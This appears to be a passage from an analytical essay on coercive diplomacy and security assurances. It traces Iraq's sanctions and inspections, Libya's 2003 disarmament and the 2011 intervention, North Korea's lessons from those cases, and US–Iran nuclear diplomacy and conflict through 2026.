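Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, predicted in early 1995 that once the United States ran out of technical and legal excuses, it would refuse to lift sanctions for political reasons. Cebul and colleagues quote him telling UNSCOM that Iraq could go from 20 percent compliance to 70 percent and see no progress from the other side. He also said that whether or not Iraq complied, "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again."

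According to Pauly, the Iraqi leadership had concluded by the end of 1995 that compliance would not bring relief. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In terms of the earlier arithmetic, he thought *a* had reached *t*, so complying would gain him nothing.

Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that his biggest problem had been persuading the Iraqis to cooperate when American leaders were politically unable to lift sanctions. A State Department official recalled that Congress would have attacked the administration if it had loosened them much. France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions gradually as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain wanted full disarmament first. Gradual relief would have let Iraq test the promise to lift sanctions before it disarmed fully, and the Security Council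 could have stopped easing them if Iraq cheated.

### 1998

Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors on August 5, 1998. In October Congress passed and Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to seek the removal of Saddam's government. On November 14, after the United States and Britain threatened to attack, Iraq agreed to cooperate again, but this did not last. The inspectors left on December 16, and the two countries then bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox.

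The November retreat suggests that Iraq still responded to threats when giving in could plausibly prevent the punishment. Iraq could avoid air strikes for a few weeks by letting inspectors work, even if it could not end the sanctions.

Shortly before the final break, Saddam told his ministers that Iraq had carried out 95 percent of the resolutions and that the last 5 percent might take ten more years. He assured them that no weapons remained: "We have nothing; not even one screw." He thought a full-scale war was unlikely but expected bombing, which he chose over further compliance. Aziz later explained that sanctions had been enough to bear, and that having inspectors as well had been too much.

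By then Iraq could also get relief without complying. Under the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which began in late 1996, it could sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods. *Regime Strategic Intent* credits the program with rescuing Iraq's economy, and estimates that Iraq earned more than $11 billion illegally between the early 1990s and 2003 through side deals, kickbacks and smuggling. It also judges that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping sanctions in practice. Saddam may therefore have defied the inspectors partly because doing so now caused Iraq less economic harm. Pauly's explanation fits the tapes from 1995 better than this later period.

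Pauly thinks the assurance problem explains Iraqi behavior best between 1993 and 1998. Once the United States openly sought a new government, the size of that demand could also explain Saddam's refusal. A coercer can promise to leave a leader in power if he gives up his weapons, but not if its goal is to remove him. The sanctions may also have stopped being coercive. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, said in 2003 that they had worked in the sense that Saddam never rebuilt his conventional army. If their purpose was to keep Iraq weak, Iraq could not have ended them by complying.

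### The ultimatum of 2003

In February 2002 President George W. Bush speculated that Saddam might change if he thought the United States would overthrow him. In April Bush told an interviewer that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go. The statements undercut each other, because only the first made Saddam's survival depend on his behavior.

In November 2002 the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, and Iraq let inspectors return. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometers and worked on dismantling them. Pauly acknowledges that his theory does not explain why Saddam readmitted the inspectors when the assurance was so weak, though by then Iraq had little left to give up.

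Robert Jervis argued in 2003, in a passage that Cebul and colleagues quote, that the Bush administration had trouble with Schelling's point about assurances, since it refused to promise that Saddam could stay in power if he gave up the forbidden weapons. Jervis was right that this removed much of Saddam's reason to comply, but such a promise would probably not have been enough, because Washington did not believe that Iraq had disarmed.

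The military buildup made restraint harder still. In early 2003 the Pentagon told the White House that its troops could not stay ready in the region through the summer heat. In January Bush told Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, that the United States would probably have to go to war, and Rice replied that he had to follow through on his threat. The troops made that threat believable, but because they could not wait through the summer, Iraq now had a deadline for proving that it had no weapons, which it had failed to do in twelve years.

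On March 17, 2003, Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country. That month Bush said privately that "if Saddam Hussein leaves, we'll go in anyway." Saddam stayed, and the invasion began when the deadline expired.

### Iran, disbelief and bad faith

Many writers think Saddam kept his disarmament ambiguous to frighten Iran. The Iraq Survey Group found some support for this. Senior Iraqi officials regarded Iran as their main enemy in the region, and Saddam believed that chemical weapons and missiles had helped save his government in the 1980s war with Iran. *Regime Strategic Intent* also treats even imagined weapons as a deterrent. Pauly found no new evidence of such a bluff, and thinks Iraq hid its past programs because it feared that admitting them would bring more punishment. Saddam could have had both motives. But a bluff meant for Iran fits poorly with his efforts to convince the UN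 that he had disarmed, and does not explain why he complained in private that disarming had earned him nothing.

A second explanation, plausible for 2003, is that Saddam did not believe the United States would invade. The National Interest's *Understanding Saddam* argues that he discounted clear signs that Washington was preparing to topple him. A former CIA officer quoted in The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* said Saddam thought he could still make a deal and could not believe the United States would eliminate his country. Pauly relies partly on Iraqi officials who thought war was inevitable. One of them told Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, that nothing either of them did would stop it. But Saddam made the major decisions himself, so his officials' fatalism is weak evidence of what he expected.

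If Saddam did doubt the threat of invasion, Iraq in 2003 is not a pure case of a believable threat with a missing assurance. The sanctions of the 1990s are a much closer example, because nobody in Baghdad could doubt them. Even if Saddam had expected an invasion, it is unclear what he could have done to prevent it. He had no weapons stockpiles to surrender, and Bush intended to send troops in even if Saddam left Iraq.

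The strongest objection to the assurance explanation is that Iraq cheated from the start. Kamil ordered the incomplete nuclear declaration in the spring of 1991, so American statements in late May probably did not cause it. Saddam already distrusted American promises before Resolution 687. In January 1991, just before the coalition attacked, he told Yemeni officials that Iraq had no guarantees even if it withdrew from Kuwait. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted to rebuild his weapons after sanctions ended, although it found no written plan for this. The United States therefore had reason to doubt Iraq's promises as well.

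Resolution 687 partly addressed that danger, because monitoring and the arms embargo would have continued after Iraq regained the right to sell its oil. Iraqi cheating also cannot fully explain the American position. When Bush and Baker said that sanctions would last as long as Saddam stayed in power, inspections had barely begun, and they could not yet know how much Iraq would reveal or destroy.

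## Libya, 2003 and 2011: disarmament followed by intervention

In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs, after American and British officials had told him repeatedly that they did not want to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States, Britain and their allies helped Libyan rebels overthrow him. North Korea has cited his fall ever since as a reason to keep its own weapons.

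Qaddafi started his nuclear program in 1970, a year after he took power, and tried to buy a finished bomb from China, Pakistan and India. In April 1986, after Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, American aircraft struck Libya and hit one of Qaddafi's homes. Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* that from then on Qaddafi wanted the bomb to deter the United States.

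In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. Britain and the United States charged two Libyan agents, and in 1992 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions to make Libya surrender them. A senior Libyan official later told an interviewer that Libya had offered to abandon its nuclear program before those sanctions began, but got a cool reception. Pauly thinks Washington wanted Qaddafi gone until about 1998, and that coercion failed in those years because this demand was too large, not because assurances were weak.

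### From Lockerbie to the secret talks

In August 1998 Britain and the United States separated their demands. The UN would suspend its sanctions if Libya sent the two suspects to the Netherlands for trial under Scottish law, but separate American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons. Jentleson and Whytock point out in *Who “Won” Libya?* that the two governments acted partly out of necessity, because African and Arab states were pressing for an end to the UN sanctions. Qaddafi surrendered the suspects on April 5, 1999, and saw the UN suspend its sanctions as promised.

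Secret talks among the three countries began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programs. Under pressure from the victims' families, the Clinton administration put Lockerbie first. It suspended the talks in 2000 for fear that they would leak during the presidential campaign. The Bush administration resumed them in October 2001. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the families $2.7 billion.

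Serious talks on the weapons began in March 2003, when Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam approached British intelligence. Washington and London told very few people. They kept the talks secret from Israel, which might have bombed Libyan sites, and from John Bolton, a senior State Department official who favored regime change.

In October 2003, American and British intelligence officers intercepted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying parts for Libya's uranium enrichment centrifuges. They told the Libyans but not the public. Qaddafi had feared that admitting to a nuclear program would give Washington an excuse to attack. He now knew that Washington already had the evidence, so a confession would reveal less. Seif al-Islam later said that the quiet handling of the seizure had persuaded his father that the two governments were acting in good faith.

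The table lists the main assurances that Jentleson and Whytock and Pauly describe.

| Date | Who gave the assurance | What they told Libya |
|---|---|---|
| February 1999 | UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, supported by South African President Nelson Mandela | Britain and the United States would not use the Lockerbie trial to undermine the government |
| From October 2001 | William Burns, US assistant secretary of state | The United States had no interest in regime change |
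| Autumn 2002 | British Prime Minister Tony Blair, by letter | A deal on weapons would bring normal relations |
| March and August 2003 | American and British officials | They would not take legal action against the government for accepting responsibility for Lockerbie |
| November 2003 | President George W. Bush, in a message that a CIA officer delivered | He had a "personal desire for friendship" |
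| December 2003 | Blair, by telephone | Both governments would respond positively if Qaddafi was explicit about his weapons |

Early in the 2003 talks, Libya asked for nonaggression pacts, but the United States and Britain refused to guarantee anything until Libya disarmed.

In mid-December 2003, American troops captured Saddam Hussein near Tikrit. Qaddafi, who was days away from announcing Libya's disarmament, suggested a delay and asked again about regime change. Blair spoke with him by telephone for half an hour, and Libya made the announcement on December 19.

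### War, sanctions or assurances

Bush credited the deal to his willingness to use force, and Vice President Dick Cheney liked to say that it came five days after Saddam's capture. Indyk replied that Libya had offered to disarm four years before the Iraq war. That offer is weaker evidence against Bush's claim than it sounds, because Libya acquired two advanced centrifuges in September 2000 and later paid the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 more. Pauly thinks Qaddafi was exploring a deal while building weapons in case it failed.

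Jentleson and Whytock consider the invasion of Iraq a factor in Libya's disarmament, but probably not the main one. They give more credit to a strategy that combined real pressure with limited demands and matched each Libyan concession with a benefit. They also point to the growing influence of Libyan officials who wanted foreign investment. Libya's oil industry relied on American equipment, and by 1999 its engineers were searching junkyards for parts. But Libya was not desperate, since its annual oil revenue had risen from under $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion from 2000 to 2003.

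Pauly puts more weight on assurances, and his best evidence is that Qaddafi became more cautious each time the American threat grew. Qaddafi expanded the nuclear program after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Around the time of the Iraq invasion, he told his foreign minister that if Libya admitted to having weapons, the Americans would use the admission against it. He nearly backed out after Saddam's capture.

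But Qaddafi gave in nine months after the invasion of Iraq and less than a week after Saddam Hussein's capture, so fear may have made him agree sooner even as it made him suspicious. Much of what is known about his thinking comes from his son and the officials who negotiated with him, and they had reasons to present the deal as a success built on trust. Pauly acknowledges that there is less direct evidence of how Libyan leaders interpreted some of these signals than of what the coercers did.

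The threat and the assurance each depended on the other, so it may be wrong to ask which mattered most. As in the earlier arithmetic, Qaddafi's incentive to disarm depended on how much safer it would make him. If he saw, say, a 20 percent chance of an American attack while he kept his weapons, even a perfect assurance could have lowered his risk by only 20 percentage points. The Iraq war may have raised that limit by making an attack seem more likely, but a greater threat would not have persuaded him to disarm if he expected an attack either way.

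### What each side delivered

Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons program, destroy its chemical weapons and scrap missiles that could carry a 500-kilogram payload more than 300 kilometers. It let inspectors in, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over designs for a nuclear warhead. By September 2004 everything it had bought from Khan's network had left the country.

How much Libya was giving up is uncertain. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of Libya's nuclear program, calls it more a plan than a program, because Libya lacked the experts to make its purchases work. American intelligence had thought Libya might be able to build a warhead by 2007, but later judged that it had overestimated Libyan capabilities. Pauly replies that Qaddafi's own belief about the program is what matters, and that Qaddafi had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

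The United States began easing its sanctions in April 2004 and lifted most of the rest that September. In 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The following year the UN General Assembly elected Libya to the Security Council. On June 26, 2006, Britain and Libya signed a joint letter in which each promised not to use or threaten force against the other's territory or political independence. The United States never put such a promise in writing. Through 2010, the coercers had largely kept their side of the bargain, and American officials were recommending the "Libya model" to other governments.

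### Did the 2011 intervention break the promise?

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and by mid-March his forces were closing in on the rebel city of Benghazi. On March 17 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. According to a UN summary in the 2011 papers of Denmark's parliament, the resolution allowed governments to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but not to send an occupation force. Air strikes began on March 19, and the campaign lasted about seven months. In October rebels captured and killed Qaddafi.

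Pauly argues that Britain broke its written pledge of 2006 and that the United States also went back on its assurance. The opposing argument is that the 2003 bargain concerned weapons and terrorism, and that Qaddafi provoked the intervention by attacking his own people. Brookings' *Everyone says the Libya intervention was a failure. They’re wrong* defends the intervention as an effort to protect civilians in a civil war that had already begun. The political scientist Alan Kuperman disputes this in the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, arguing that the uprising was violent from the start, that Qaddafi did not target civilians, and that NATO mainly wanted to overthrow him.

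The British pledge contained no exception for how Qaddafi treated Libyans, though Britain could argue that a Security Council mandate took priority. That argument justifies protecting Benghazi better than it justifies months of helping rebels bring down the government. The American case is less clear, because in 2001 Burns had only described American aims, which can change. An assurance that protected Qaddafi whatever he did after disarming would have let him kill protesters without risking intervention. But an autocrat can expect to face a revolt someday and to put it down by force, so an assurance that lapses when he uses force may fail him when he most needs it.

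The decision in Washington is a bigger problem for the idea that concern for their reputations makes leaders keep their promises. Pauly compared memoirs by President Obama and his advisers and found no sign that any senior official raised the 2003 deal in the debate over intervention. A few junior staff members warned that attacking Libya might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on. Burns, who was there, later wrote that Qaddafi had kept his side of the bargain. The officials seem hardly to have considered the damage to American credibility, let alone decided that saving lives justified it.

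Nobody can know whether Qaddafi would have survived if he had kept his nuclear program. It might never have produced a bomb, and a bomb would not have stopped the revolt, though it might have kept NATO out. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The “Libya Model” and What’s Next in North Korea*, an unnamed South Korean predicts that North Korea's leaders would threaten to use their weapons to stay in power during a collapse, and that even a bluff would change how other countries responded.

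South Africa had much less to fear than Libya when it disarmed. President F. W. de Klerk had its six nuclear bombs dismantled in secret around 1990 and revealed this in 1993. By the time they were dismantled, Cuban troops were leaving neighboring Angola and the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the dangers that had justified the bombs were fading, and no great power was threatening to invade. De Klerk was also negotiating an end to apartheid, the other main reason for sanctions. Qaddafi had no plans to step aside, but de Klerk's government was preparing to share power and then hold an election it expected to lose, so it did not need a promise that it could stay in power. Some of its leaders also did not want to leave the bombs to their successors.

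### What North Korea concluded

Before 2011, Western governments had held up Libya's bargain to North Korea as a path to normal relations (PRI 2011). On March 22, 2011, days after the bombing began, the North Korean foreign ministry called that bargain "a mode of aggression". It said the United States had used "sweet words" about guaranteeing Libya's security to disarm the country and then swallow it up by force. Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense* printed the statement at length. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that anyone in the North Korean elite who still favored giving up the country's weapons would now keep quiet.

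Libya was probably not the reason North Korea kept its weapons. North Korea had already tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, and by 2011 disarmament talks had been stalled for more than two years, according to No Base Stories Korea's *US dismisses N. Korea's claim* (2011). Its government also had an obvious interest in publicizing an example that made its policy look wise. After another nuclear test in February 2013, its news agency again spoke of the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their programs halfway, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*.

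The phrase "Libya model" caused a quarrel in 2018, as President Trump prepared to meet the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, said in April that he had the Libya model of 2003 and 2004 in mind, meaning that North Korea should hand over its program quickly and completely. North Korean officials took the phrase as a reference to Qaddafi's fate and threatened to call off the meeting. Trump tried to calm them by saying Kim would stay in power under a deal, but added that what happened to Libya would probably happen to North Korea without one. Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning. Choe Son Hui, a North Korean vice foreign minister, responded with insults, and Trump canceled the meeting, though it went ahead in June.

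Bolton had offered Libya as an example of how to disarm, but within weeks Trump and Pence were using it as an example of what happens to countries that refuse. Qaddafi had not refused, so their threat reminded Kim that the United States had helped overthrow a leader who gave up his weapons. Trump and Kim met again in 2019 but never agreed on a trade of disarmament for sanctions relief.

Kim returned to the subject on September 21, 2025, in a speech published as *Let Us Work Hard for the Dignity and Comprehensive Prosperity* (2025). He said that the world knew well what the United States did to countries after disarming them, and that American and South Korean leaders would never stop trying to bring down his system, whatever they said about dialogue. He said he was willing to meet Trump if Washington dropped its demand for denuclearization. UN News' *Denuclearization ‘tantamount’ to surrendering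 sovereignty* (2025) reported that a week later, North Korea's vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that giving up the weapons would amount to surrendering sovereignty.

In March 2026 Kim rejected trading North Korea's nuclear weapons for economic benefits or security guarantees, according to KSL's *Kim Jong Un says North Korea's nuclear status is irreversible, threatens South*. He also accused the United States of "state terrorism and aggression", apparently referring to the war in the Middle East, according to Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026). Yang Moo-jin, a South Korean scholar quoted by DW, thought recent events had strengthened Pyongyang's old argument that its government needs nuclear weapons to survive. In September Choe, now foreign minister, said the country would keep them "forever", as Hou reported in *North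 Korea slams ‘unrealistic’ calls for denuclearization by US, ROK, Japan* (2026).

Some of this may be bargaining, since a government that wants to be accepted as a nuclear power has reason to sound unwilling to compromise. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said in November 2026 that Kim Jong Un wanted the weapons to keep his government in power, according to Jooheon Kim's *Rubio says Kim Jong Un wants nukes for regime survival* (2026). If so, a written guarantee like the one Britain gave Libya would be a poor substitute for them.

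In his 2025 brief on Korea, Pauly recommends that Washington and Seoul set aside talk of denuclearization and pursue a freeze on the North's arsenal, beginning with steps such as hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. He also wants them to avoid showing off their ability to kill North Korean leaders. A freeze would require much less trust than disarmament, because Kim would keep the weapons he already has and could resume building if the Americans cheated. Kim has not shown much interest so far. In November 2026 he ignored Trump's offer to meet during the president's trip to Asia, and days later he called for more nuclear weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

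## Iran, 2013 to 2026: agreements, withdrawal and war

In July 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying with it. American aircraft bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026, both times after new nuclear talks had begun. In December 2026 the two countries were still exchanging strikes, and Iran wanted American concessions before it would negotiate.

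### What moved Iran before 2015

The dispute became public in 2002, when satellite images exposed a hidden plant for enriching uranium at Natanz. Uranium enriched to a low level can fuel a power reactor, while highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb.

In Pauly's account, neither pressure nor goodwill worked alone. In 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that "security assurances are not on the table". The UN imposed sanctions that December, and Iran kept enriching uranium. In 2009 President Obama held off on new sanctions and wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to propose direct talks, but that failed too. The United States and Europe then applied much harsher sanctions, and Iran's crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013. The Pentagon also deployed a bomb designed to reach deeply buried sites, such as the enrichment plant at Fordow. Secret talks between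 the United States and Iran began in Oman in the summer of 2012.

In August 2013, American negotiators said they might accept very limited enrichment in Iran under close monitoring. Some analysts think this offer made the agreement possible, but Pauly gives it less weight. The great powers had already indicated in 2006 that a final deal could leave Iran with some enrichment, and Iran had not changed its position. The 2006 offer, however, required Iran to stop enriching before talks could start, whereas an interim deal in November 2013 let it continue at low levels.

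In the earlier arithmetic, accepting enrichment mainly lowered *v*, the value to Iran of what it had to give up. It may also have worked as an assurance, because a country that keeps some of its centrifuges can expand enrichment again if the other side cheats. Khrushchev similarly kept most of his missiles in 1962.

Pauly gives more credit to the Obama administration's efforts to make sanctions relief believable. The administration separated sanctions over the nuclear program from those over missiles, terrorism and human rights. This was difficult because Washington had been adding sanctions since 1979, often for several reasons at once. It had officially penalized Iran's central bank for money laundering, for example, though the real target was the nuclear program. The negotiators kept the money-laundering label but reconnected the bank to the international payments system. The final agreement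 also prohibited reimposing the same sanctions under a different justification.

Iran also worried about Congress. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that a future president could cancel the deal with "the stroke of a pen". The administration negotiated a law under which opponents would in practice need two-thirds of both houses to block the deal. The law made Obama's promise of sanctions relief more credible but did not bind his successor.

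The administration also worked to restrain Israel, whose leaders seriously considered attacking Iran between 2010 and 2012. It refused to supply the refueling aircraft and heavy bombs that Israel lacked, and showed Israeli officials its own attack plans. It sent senior officials to Israel so often that an Israeli strike would probably have embarrassed one of them. By the fall of 2012, reports of an imminent strike had died down.

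Finally, as with Libya, American officials already knew a good deal about Iran's past weapons research, and they did not make Iran confess to it.

The timing fits Pauly's argument, but it does not show that assurances mattered more than pressure. Sanctions hurt Iran most in the same years that American assurances improved, and Iran signed the interim deal eighteen months before Congress passed its law. Pauly's stronger evidence comes from the years after 2018, when pressure returned without assurances.

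### The 2015 agreement and snapback

Under the agreement, known as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran removed two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. It agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, to redesign a reactor that could have produced plutonium, and to accept intrusive inspections. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted their nuclear sanctions. Iran's economy grew by 13.4 percent in 2016, though many foreign banks stayed away because they feared American fines.

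The coercers worried that Iran would cheat once the sanctions were gone and that Russia or China would then veto new ones. They therefore included a procedure called snapback, which let any party to the agreement notify the Security Council of a serious violation. Unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to keep the sanctions lifted, the old UN sanctions returned automatically. Any one of the United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

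This reversed the rule for Iraq, where a single veto could block relief. Iran got relief soon after it carried out its main nuclear steps, but a single veto could take it away. Snapback made relief safer for the coercers to grant but less secure for Iran, which had no comparable way to force the United States to keep its sanctions lifted. Iran's main remedy was to stop observing the nuclear limits, and the agreement recorded that Iran would treat renewed sanctions as grounds for doing so.

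Snapback also could not stop the United States from restoring its own sanctions, which mattered more to Iran's oil trade than the UN's did.

### The American withdrawal

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed American nuclear-related sanctions. His administration made twelve demands of Iran, covering missiles and regional policy as well as nuclear work. The other parties objected, but Washington threatened to punish foreign companies that kept trading with Iran, and most of them left.

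This undid one of the main assurances of 2015. Colin Kahl, an Obama adviser, told Pauly that Iran had expected the Europeans and the Security Council to restrain the United States, and thought Washington would be the one isolated if it cheated. A coalition can make a promise more believable only if its other members can respond when the strongest one breaks it.

Pauly treats the next two years as a natural experiment. When Iran was making concessions between 2013 and 2015, its oil exports were down to just over one million barrels a day. They had fallen back to that level by mid-2018 and were below half a million in 2020. This time Iran made no concessions and gradually abandoned the limits, eventually enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

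The comparison is good evidence that economic pain alone was not enough, but more than the assurances had changed. The demands were much larger, and Iran could hope that Trump would lose the 2020 election. Its leaders may also have found it politically hard to sign another deal so soon after the United States had abandoned one.

In 2021 the Biden administration tried to revive the agreement. After six rounds of talks the negotiators had settled most of the technical questions, but Iran wanted a written commitment that no future president would withdraw. Abbas Araghchi, then deputy foreign minister, said Iran had to be sure that Trump's withdrawal would not be repeated. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make", and the agreement was not revived.

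The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, after offering to delay if Iran gave inspectors access and resumed talks with Washington. By the time UN sanctions returned the following month, Israel and the United States had bombed Iran.

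### Two wars and a memorandum

Trump opened new nuclear talks with Iran in 2025. As Gambrell reported in *US envoys arrive in Qatar for meetings on Iran* (2026), two rounds of diplomacy collapsed, and a war followed each one. The table's 2026 dates come mainly from the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) and Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

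| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 13, 2025 | Israel attacks Iran, two days before the next scheduled round of American–Iranian talks |
| June 22, 2025 | The United States bombs three Iranian nuclear sites; a ceasefire follows two days later |
| February 28, 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran, which strikes back at Israel, American bases and Gulf states and closes the Strait of Hormuz |
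| April 8 | The United States and Iran begin a ceasefire that Pakistan helped broker |
| June 17 | Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, sign a memorandum to end the war |
| Late June | The United States blames Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliates |
| August 17 | The sixty days set aside for a final agreement run out |
| September 24 | Iran offers to reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks within seven days if the United States meets its conditions |
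| December 5 | Araghchi, now foreign minister, says Iran will negotiate if Washington is serious |

Trump ordered the June 2025 strikes without the congressional approval that some lawmakers said he needed. The opening attack of 2026 killed Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Nuclear negotiations were under way when the attack came, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026).

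In the fourteen-paragraph June memorandum, the United States, Iran and their allies declared an end to military operations on all fronts, including Lebanon, where Israel was fighting the Iranian-backed militia Hezbollah. They also pledged "not to initiate any war or military operation against each other".

Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its stockpile of enriched uranium inside the country under international supervision. The memorandum left the future of enrichment to the final agreement.

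Washington would let Iran sell oil immediately and would end all sanctions as part of a final agreement. The Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the memorandum itself would only waive sanctions, so the United States could bring them back. The memorandum also provided for a rebuilding fund if the two sides reached a final deal. Leaked drafts put the fund at $300 billion or more.

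The Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas, was to reopen at once, and the United States would lift its blockade of Iranian ports. But under the memorandum Iran and Oman were also to define the strait's "future administration", and Iran wanted to make money from the strait.

Within a week the two governments publicly disagreed about what they had signed. Trump said Iran had accepted nuclear inspections into "infinity", which Tehran denied, according to Gulf Times' *US, Iran spar over nuclear checks* (2026). The fighting resumed a few days later. Anna and Madhani, in *Iran proposes a deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), attribute the collapse to renewed Iranian attacks on shipping. Iran maintains that the United States broke its commitments.

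Iran also faced an assurance problem. Its ability to close the strait was its best means of pressure on Washington, but the easier the strait was to close, the less anyone could rely on a promise to keep it open. Trita Parsi, an analyst who attended Araghchi's private briefing in September, told the Associated Press of "deep suspicion" that Iran might reopen the strait only long enough to sell more oil.

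In the fall, Washington combined threats with approaches through mediators. Vice President JD Vance sent Iran a letter while Trump threatened new strikes after the November elections (The National, *Trump downplays Vance letter sent to Iran*, 2026). In early November, Iran submitted a nuclear proposal through Qatar but insisted that the United States first meet seven demands, according to *Iran holds firm on seven demands* (The Express Tribune, 2026). In December, Ravid reported in *Scoop* (2026) that no direct talks were planned, mainly because of these preconditions.

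### Promises about Israel

The seven demands included an end to the war on all fronts, the release of frozen Iranian money and an end to the blockade, according to ANI's *Iran Sets Seven Conditions for Talks with US to End War* (2026). Araghchi said in December that Iran's demands were already in the June memorandum. He suggested that the United States could instead start with smaller steps to build confidence, Xinhua reported in *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

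Iran also wants protection from another attack. In August, Press TV's *Without a binding ‘no aggression, no threat’ US guarantee, no war-ending deal* (2026), a commentary from the Iranian state broadcaster, demanded a binding and enforceable American commitment not to attack or threaten Iran or its allies. In December Araghchi said that even an interim deal should end the war in Lebanon, according to Geo News' *Tehran lays down conditions for US diplomacy* (2026). That would require Israel, as well as the United States, to stop fighting.

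Jake Sullivan, who took part in the secret talks before 2015, told Pauly that even then the Iranians had wanted an American promise not to attack and, he believed, some language that would cover Israel too.

An American promise that does not cover Israeli attacks could do little to reassure Iran. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after complying Iran would face a 10 percent chance of an American attack and an independent 40 percent chance of an Israeli one. The chance of at least one attack would then be 46 percent. A perfectly reliable promise about American forces would lower it only to 40 percent. If the United States could also halve the Israeli risk, the chance would fall to 20 percent.

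The United States can control its own aircraft, but it can only influence Israel, which has its own army and fears an Iranian bomb. Washington could threaten to withhold weapons or air defense support. But carrying out that threat would endanger an ally and anger Israel's supporters in Congress, so both Iran and Israel might doubt that Washington would do it. An ally that dislikes a deal also has a reason to attack before anyone signs it, so progress in the talks could increase the danger of an attack.

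Iran also struggles to tell whether Washington tried to stop an Israeli attack, let it happen or quietly approved it. Kahl thought Iranian leaders would assume in every case that Israel had American permission. Before 2015 this belief helped, because it made American restraint look like a promise on behalf of both countries. But it also means that an Israeli attack during negotiations, like the one in June 2025, can discredit American promises even if Washington did not want the attack.

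The most believable promise the United States could make to Iran about Israel is probably that it won't help Israel attack. Obama withheld refueling aircraft and heavy bombs from Israel, but he persuaded it to hold back partly by showing that the United States could destroy Fordow on its own. Reassuring Israel in this way strengthened the threat to Iran. Withholding help would also protect Iran less now, since Israel showed in 2025 that it could bomb Iran and kill its commanders before the United States joined in.

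To address the problem, the 2026 memorandum covered the allies of both sides, but only Trump and Pezeshkian signed it. In *Iran will reopen the Strait of Hormuz and can sell oil freely* (2026), Gambrell, Miller and colleagues called the Lebanon clause one of the most delicate parts of the deal because of Israel's position. Iran would similarly have to be responsible for Hezbollah's actions.

Even a reliable promise about Israel would not have been enough in February 2026, because the United States joined that attack from the start.

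### What force gained and what it cost

One argument for force is that it damaged Iran's nuclear program. The Arms Control Association, which opposed the attacks, acknowledges that the June 2025 strikes set the program back and stopped Iran from enriching uranium to near weapons grade. It adds that key materials and technology survived, and that the 2026 attacks did not fundamentally change the program's status. Whatever damage they did, the attacks were brute force rather than coercion, since Iran did not choose to stop.

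Force may also have won some concessions. In June 2026 Iran agreed to dilute its stockpile, which neither Trump's sanctions after 2018 nor Biden's diplomacy had achieved. In September, while the blockade and new sanctions were hurting its economy, Iran offered to reopen the strait within a week, and its nuclear proposal followed in November. An Iranian spokesman said the blockade only made Iran more determined, but he would have said this whether or not the blockade was working.

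These gains look smaller next to the 2015 agreement, under which Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium without a war. Reopening the strait would only undo a closure that Iran imposed in response to the attack. The United States also offered more in 2026 than in 2015, including immediate oil sales and an eventual end to all sanctions. Gambrell and colleagues judged that Iran would get several benefits up front and give up little in return.

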